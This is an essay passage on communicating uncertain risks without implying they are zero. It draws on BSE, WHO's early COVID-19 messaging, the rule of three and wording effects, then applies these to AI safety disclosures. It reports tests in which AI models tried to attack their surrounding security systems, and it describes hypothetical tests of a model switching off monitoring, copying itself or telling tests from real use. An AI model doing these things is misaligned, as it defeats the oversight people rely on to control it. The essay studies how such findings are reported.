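Finally, the sea rises slowly enough for planners to adjust their plans. A city can build a sea wall on foundations strong enough for a taller one, watch the satellite measurements, and add height if the ice begins to move faster. The IPCC now also shows when the sea might reach a given height, because it is certain to reach the lower heights and only the timing is uncertain. An AI panel could likewise decide in advance how to respond to a particular warning sign. But it would have to choose the sign without a model of what comes next, and it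 could not be sure of having decades, or even months, to respond.

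## How can an unknown risk be described without implying that it is zero?

An official can truthfully say "there is no evidence of harm" whether or not anyone has looked for it, and listeners may take this as evidence that there is no harm. IPCC authors made a similar inference when they admitted that they could not quantify the ice-sheet risk and then called it low. Public health officials have had the same problem with new diseases, and two cases are well documented.

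### When finding nothing is reassuring

A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found any harm that existed. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a new chemical causes cancer, and a study that never reports false effects finds nothing. If the study would detect a real effect 90% of the time, then by Bayes' theorem your estimate should fall to about 9%. If it would detect a real effect only 20% of the time, your estimate should fall only to about 44%. If nobody has done a study, your estimate should stay at 50%.

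A spokesperson could say "there is no evidence that this chemical causes cancer" in all three cases. Usually only the spokesperson knows how good the search was. Listeners can also reasonably assume that officials wouldn't mention a lack of evidence unless they had looked for some.

### British beef

BSE, or "mad cow disease", is a fatal brain disease that vets identified in British cattle in 1986. According to the European Environment Agency, a senior agriculture official told colleagues in early 1988 that they did not know whether people could catch it. The official added that there was no evidence that people could, but that nobody could say there was no risk.

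That was a fair summary, but the missing evidence could hardly have existed yet. BSE takes years to produce symptoms, and no test at the time could reliably detect it in live cattle before they fell ill. Nobody would have seen human cases in 1988 even if beef had been infecting people, so the lack of cases was almost no evidence that beef was safe.

Officials' optimism rested partly on scrapie, a similar disease in sheep that people had lived with for more than two centuries without known harm. The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) describes how growing knowledge threw doubt on the theory that BSE would behave like scrapie. In 1990, for example, a pet cat died of a similar brain disease, which scrapie was not known to cause in cats. The government did not conceal these doubts, but it didn't tell the public that BSE now seemed more likely to be able to infect people. It kept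 saying that beef was safe, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera.

The reassurance that beef was safe also depended on the government's 1989 ban on cattle brains, spinal cords and some other organs in human food. Lord Phillips, who led the inquiry, cleared the government of lying. But in The Independent's *Public misled over BSE*, he criticises it for not always explaining that beef was supposed to be safe because those parts had been removed. People who heard only "beef is safe" could conclude that BSE couldn't infect anyone, and had no reason to ask whether abattoirs were removing the parts properly.

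In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form of the disease has since killed more than 170 people there.

### The WHO's message of January 2020

The World Health Organization (WHO) had much less time. In early January 2020 it knew of 41 confirmed cases of a new coronavirus in the Chinese city of Wuhan, and it had to tell the world whether the virus spread from person to person. The table shows how its wording changed. Most entries come from the timeline WHO (2020) later published.

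| Date | What WHO told the public about spread between people |
|---|---|
| 12 January | No clear evidence of it |
| 14 January, press briefing | Limited spread is "certainly possible" |
| 14 January, Twitter | Preliminary Chinese investigations found no clear evidence of it |
| 16 January | WHO cannot exclude limited spread |
| 19 January | There is evidence of limited spread |
| 21 January | It is now very clear that there is at least some |
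| 23 January | It is occurring |

The entry for 12 January is from WHO's *COVID-19* (2020), a notice that also reported no infections among healthcare workers. Science Chronicle (2020) adds that Chinese authorities had identified 763 close contacts for monitoring. If doctors had reliably tested all 763 and found no infections, that would have been good evidence that the virus did not spread easily. But watching people for illness can miss mild cases, and WHO's risk assessment of 14 January called for more investigation of cases with mild or no symptoms.

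WHO's tweet that there was "no clear evidence" was accurate about the 41 cases but left out the general evidence for expecting spread. At the briefing on 14 January, WHO officials based their warning on experience with other respiratory viruses, which often spread between people. Business Insider repeats a report by the journalist Julian Borger that WHO sent the tweet because some people there were uncomfortable with the warning. If that is right, WHO meant the tweet to balance the warning, but many more people remember the tweet.

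People also shortened WHO's statement that "preliminary" investigations had found "no clear evidence" of human-to-human transmission. Fox News' *WHO haunted by January tweet saying China found no human transmission* quotes those words in full, but its headline drops them and turns a lack of clear evidence into a finding that there was no transmission.

On 23 January, WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) confirmed that the virus was spreading between people, with each patient infecting an estimated 1.4 to 2.5 others. The same day, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told reporters that there was no evidence of spread between people outside China, "but that doesn't mean it won't happen". The caveat made this a much better description of the risk, and a week later four countries outside China had evidence of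 such spread. But the caveat was easy to lose. The Indian newspaper The Pioneer included it in its report but not in the headline, *No evidence of virus spread between humans outside China*.

Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* describes a more radical remedy. The Independent Panel that reviewed the pandemic response saw a case for assuming that any new pathogen of this type will spread between people unless evidence indicates otherwise. That assumption is reasonable because doctors know how similar viruses behave. Choosing a starting assumption is harder for AI far more capable than humans, because researchers disagree about what, if anything, is similar to it.

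### The rule of three

Even a thorough search that finds nothing leaves room for some risk. As a rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in n comparable trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 trials.

To see why, suppose the rate is exactly 1%. Each trial then has a 99% chance of passing without the event, so the chance that all 300 do is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean record even less likely, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. That figure is an upper limit. The rate could be zero, but 300 trials cannot show that it is.

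The rule applies to safety tests on AI. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes tests that tempted its models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned task. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model tried to do so in 56% of the tests and that its newer Astra model never did. If OpenAI had run 100 such tests, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 10,000 tests without an attempt, it could be as high as 0.03%, and at that rate, 100 million uses could lead to 30,000 incidents.

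The trials must also be comparable to the situation in question. OpenAI notes that its figures describe behaviour in tests without the usual cyber safeguards, not in normal use. Results for one model may also not hold for the next. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting security flaws, but much less likely to attack systems it was supposed to leave alone.

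A safe record is even less informative about a permanent loss of human control. If today's systems are not capable enough to take control and keep it, people would have seen no such catastrophe so far whether or not a far more capable system would cause one, so the record should hardly change anyone's estimate. The absence of human cases of BSE in 1988 was uninformative for the same reason. A million more safe conversations with a chatbot would tighten the limit on how often it misbehaves in conversation, but not the limit on what its successors might do.

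Tests on current systems can still be useful. If capabilities grow in small steps and researchers test each new system, the latest results may be a fair guide to the next system. They become a worse guide as new systems differ more from the ones tested, and nobody knows how quickly this happens.

### "Some possibility" and "quite uncertain"

Two phrases can describe the same probability but influence people in opposite ways. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun call this property of a phrase its directionality. "There is some possibility" draws attention to how something might happen, while "it is quite uncertain" draws attention to how it might not.

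In a 1999 experiment, people considered whether a friend should try a new medical treatment. Most recommended it when there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a minority did when its helping was "quite uncertain", although people give the two phrases similar numerical probabilities. WHO's statements of 14 January 2020 about spread between people differed in the same way. Both were fair descriptions of what WHO knew, but "certainly possible" directs attention towards such spread, while "no clear evidence" directs it away.

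A number can lead people to think about why something might happen or why it might not. In another study, Teigen and Brun asked people to complete sentences such as "The operation has a 30% chance of success, because". Some gave reasons why it might succeed and others gave reasons why it might fail. A person who hears that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe might likewise think about how it could happen, or about the 90% chance that it won't.

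By this account, "cannot rule out" directs attention towards an outcome but gives almost no information about its likelihood. The phrase applies both to a fair coin landing heads ten times in a row, which is very unlikely, and to rain in London next week, which is likely. Nobody appears to have tested how people interpret it. The closest evidence is a 2013 study of the word "can" by Teigen and Petra Filkuková. People tended to use "can" for extreme outcomes, but those who read such statements thought the outcomes fairly probable. If "cannot rule out" works the same way, some listeners will take it as a forecast when the speaker meant only to admit a gap in knowledge.

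### What "cannot rule out" meant for Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The term comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that bases safeguards on what a model can do. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High, the level below.

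OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases the statement on strong results in internal tests over the previous few days and on expert assessments. It also reports that OpenAI tightened security, monitored Astra for risky actions and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) put the original phrase in its first sentence. Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026) changed it to "may hit" in the headline but explained in the article that OpenAI could not rule it out.

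OpenAI soon changed its own wording in the same direction. By 18 August, it was describing preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, it concluded that Astra did. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known security flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 that researchers had disclosed more recently. During that test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release at the Critical level.

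In one case, a possibility described with the words "cannot rule out" came true within 25 days, so anyone who took the phrase as legal caution about a remote possibility was wrong. One case cannot show how often this happens. Companies also use the phrase when their rules require precautions unless they can show that a model is below a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them, although it had not determined that it did. The phrase can therefore mean either "we have strong signs" or "our tests aren't good enough to tell", and listeners need to know which is meant.

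OpenAI gave its reasons, so a careful reader could tell that it had signs of the capability and not just a gap in its tests. It could have been clearer by also saying how likely it thought the finding was and when it expected to know. Those questions are easier to answer about hacking than about loss of control, because OpenAI could settle whether Astra has the hacking capability by giving it more systems to break into, but no known test would settle the question of loss of control.

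People could also misread the announcement of 1 September in the way they misread statements about beef. OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release Astra, and it limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. Shortening this to "OpenAI says Astra is safe" leaves out the safeguards on which the judgement depends.

### When precautions cause alarm

Officials who try not to sound too reassuring may cause more alarm than they intend. Wiedemann and Schütz tested this in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (2005), using the example of electromagnetic fields from mobile phones and masts. Scientists had not shown these fields to be harmful but could not prove them safe.

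In the first experiment, 246 students and employees at the University of Innsbruck read a short text about "electrosmog", a popular name for these fields. Every version included an international commission's view that existing limits protected people adequately. Some participants also read about a precaution, such as keeping exposure as low as possible, keeping masts away from schools and hospitals, or adopting much stricter limits, as Switzerland had. These participants felt more threatened than the others. The effect was small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

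Half the texts also said that some scientists argued there was substantial uncertainty about whether current protection was sufficient. This addition made no reliable difference to how threatened people felt or how good they thought the scientific knowledge was. With about 120 people reading each version, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, but people clearly reacted more to what authorities did than to a general statement of doubt.

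In the second experiment, 84 people read a similar text, and some of them read a version that also said many local authorities wanted residents to help decide where masts should go. This addition did not reliably change how threatened people felt, but it lowered their trust in public health protection by about half a standard deviation. The uncertainty sentence again had no reliable effect.

Wiedemann and Schütz conclude that precautions meant to calm people may frighten them, and most later studies of mobile phones support this. However, *When precaution creates misunderstandings*, a study in nine countries, found the effect in some places but not others.

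The texts may also have increased the effect by contradicting themselves. The commission considered the existing limits adequate, but the next sentence introduced a precaution with "Nevertheless" or described Switzerland tightening its limits. A reader could reasonably conclude that someone did not believe the reassurance. A text that explained why a precaution made sense despite the lack of proven harm might have had a smaller effect.

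Greater concern isn't always an error. When a health authority takes a precaution, people learn that informed officials think the danger is serious enough to justify it, so it is reasonable to worry a little more. In the Astra case, these results suggest that OpenAI's decision to pause work would have worried readers more than the words "cannot rule out". That would be a fair reaction, because the pause was better evidence of what OpenAI thought.

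### Four ways to avoid suggesting zero

Telling people that uncertainty is normal is the remedy that has been tested most directly. In the spring of 2020, Han and colleagues showed about 1,500 American adults messages about COVID-19. People who read about scientific uncertainty reacted against it in their thoughts, feelings and intentions. These reactions were weaker among people who also read that uncertainty is normal and expected with a new disease. The finding is encouraging, but the study measured reactions to a single message at the start of a pandemic that was visibly under way. Calling uncertainty normal could also make a danger sound routine, so a speaker discussing AI would need to add that normal uncertainty does not mean safety.

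Wiedemann and Schütz found that telling people what precautions are being taken can raise concern and lower trust. But it also shows them that the speaker does not think the risk is zero, and lets them check whether the precautions work. Morton and colleagues' climate studies suggest that uncertainty discourages people less when a message emphasises that they may be able to prevent the harm.

The experiments in Gustafson and Rice's review give only mixed support for telling people what would change the judgement. The benefit may come later, since admitting uncertainty about a vaccine protected trust when the original claim turned out to be wrong. A specific sign to watch for is also more useful than a general reminder that "science evolves". On 14 January 2020, WHO could have told people that a single infected nurse, or a patient with no link to the market, would be strong evidence of spread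 between people. Readers could then have understood the following week's news without waiting for WHO to revise its assessment.

Saying what researchers looked for has the strongest rationale of these approaches but has hardly been tested. It gives listeners what they need to judge whether finding nothing means anything. The nearest evidence is Nakayachi's finding that explaining a forecast's limitations can raise trust. Many listeners will not work out what a search could have missed, so the speaker has to tell them. For example, "we tested 50 patients' families, but our test misses people without symptoms" is more helpful than "we tested 50 patients' families".

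### Rewriting one statement

Suppose an AI company announces, "We have tested our new model extensively and found no evidence that it could escape human control." This could be true, but it leaves out what the tests were, whether they could have found the problem, and whether the company is relying on any safeguards. A newspaper would probably shorten it to "AI cannot escape human control, says company".

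The company could use all four remedies and write this instead:

"We do not know how likely people are to lose control of this model or a more capable one. This spring we put it in 3,000 simulated situations where it could have switched off its monitoring or copied itself to another computer, and it did neither. In situations like those, it would probably do one or the other less than once in 1,000 times. The tests cannot show what it would do if it could tell a test from real use, and we can learn very little from them about more capable models. For now we run it only with monitoring that can stop it, and an outside team checks that monitoring every month. We will withdraw the model if it ever tries to evade the monitoring. Uncertainty like this is normal with a new technology, but it does not mean the model is safe."

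The one in 1,000 figure comes from the rule of three, and the next sentence explains why it doesn't apply to other situations. The commitment to withdraw the model gives people something specific to hold the company to. The statement gives no probability for a loss of control because readers could mistake a guess for a measurement.

It is also about eight times as long as the original, and most people will hear only a sentence of it, so the order matters. A journalist who shortens "It behaved safely in 3,000 tests, but we do not know whether people could lose control of it" may keep only the tests, as The Pioneer's headline kept only the first half of Tedros's sentence. If the halves were reversed, the same cut would leave "we do not know whether people could lose control of it", which is more worrying but still true. A company that wants to sell the model will prefer to put the tests first,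 so a regulator could reasonably require it to put the uncertainty first.

Nobody has tested this rewriting, and Wiedemann and Schütz's results suggest that the sentence about monitoring may worry some readers more than the reassurance alone would. But leaving it out would be worse, because people don't ask about safeguards they don't know they depend on. Few people in Britain knew that the safety of their beef depended on how well abattoirs removed cattle brains and spinal cords, so they did not ask about it.
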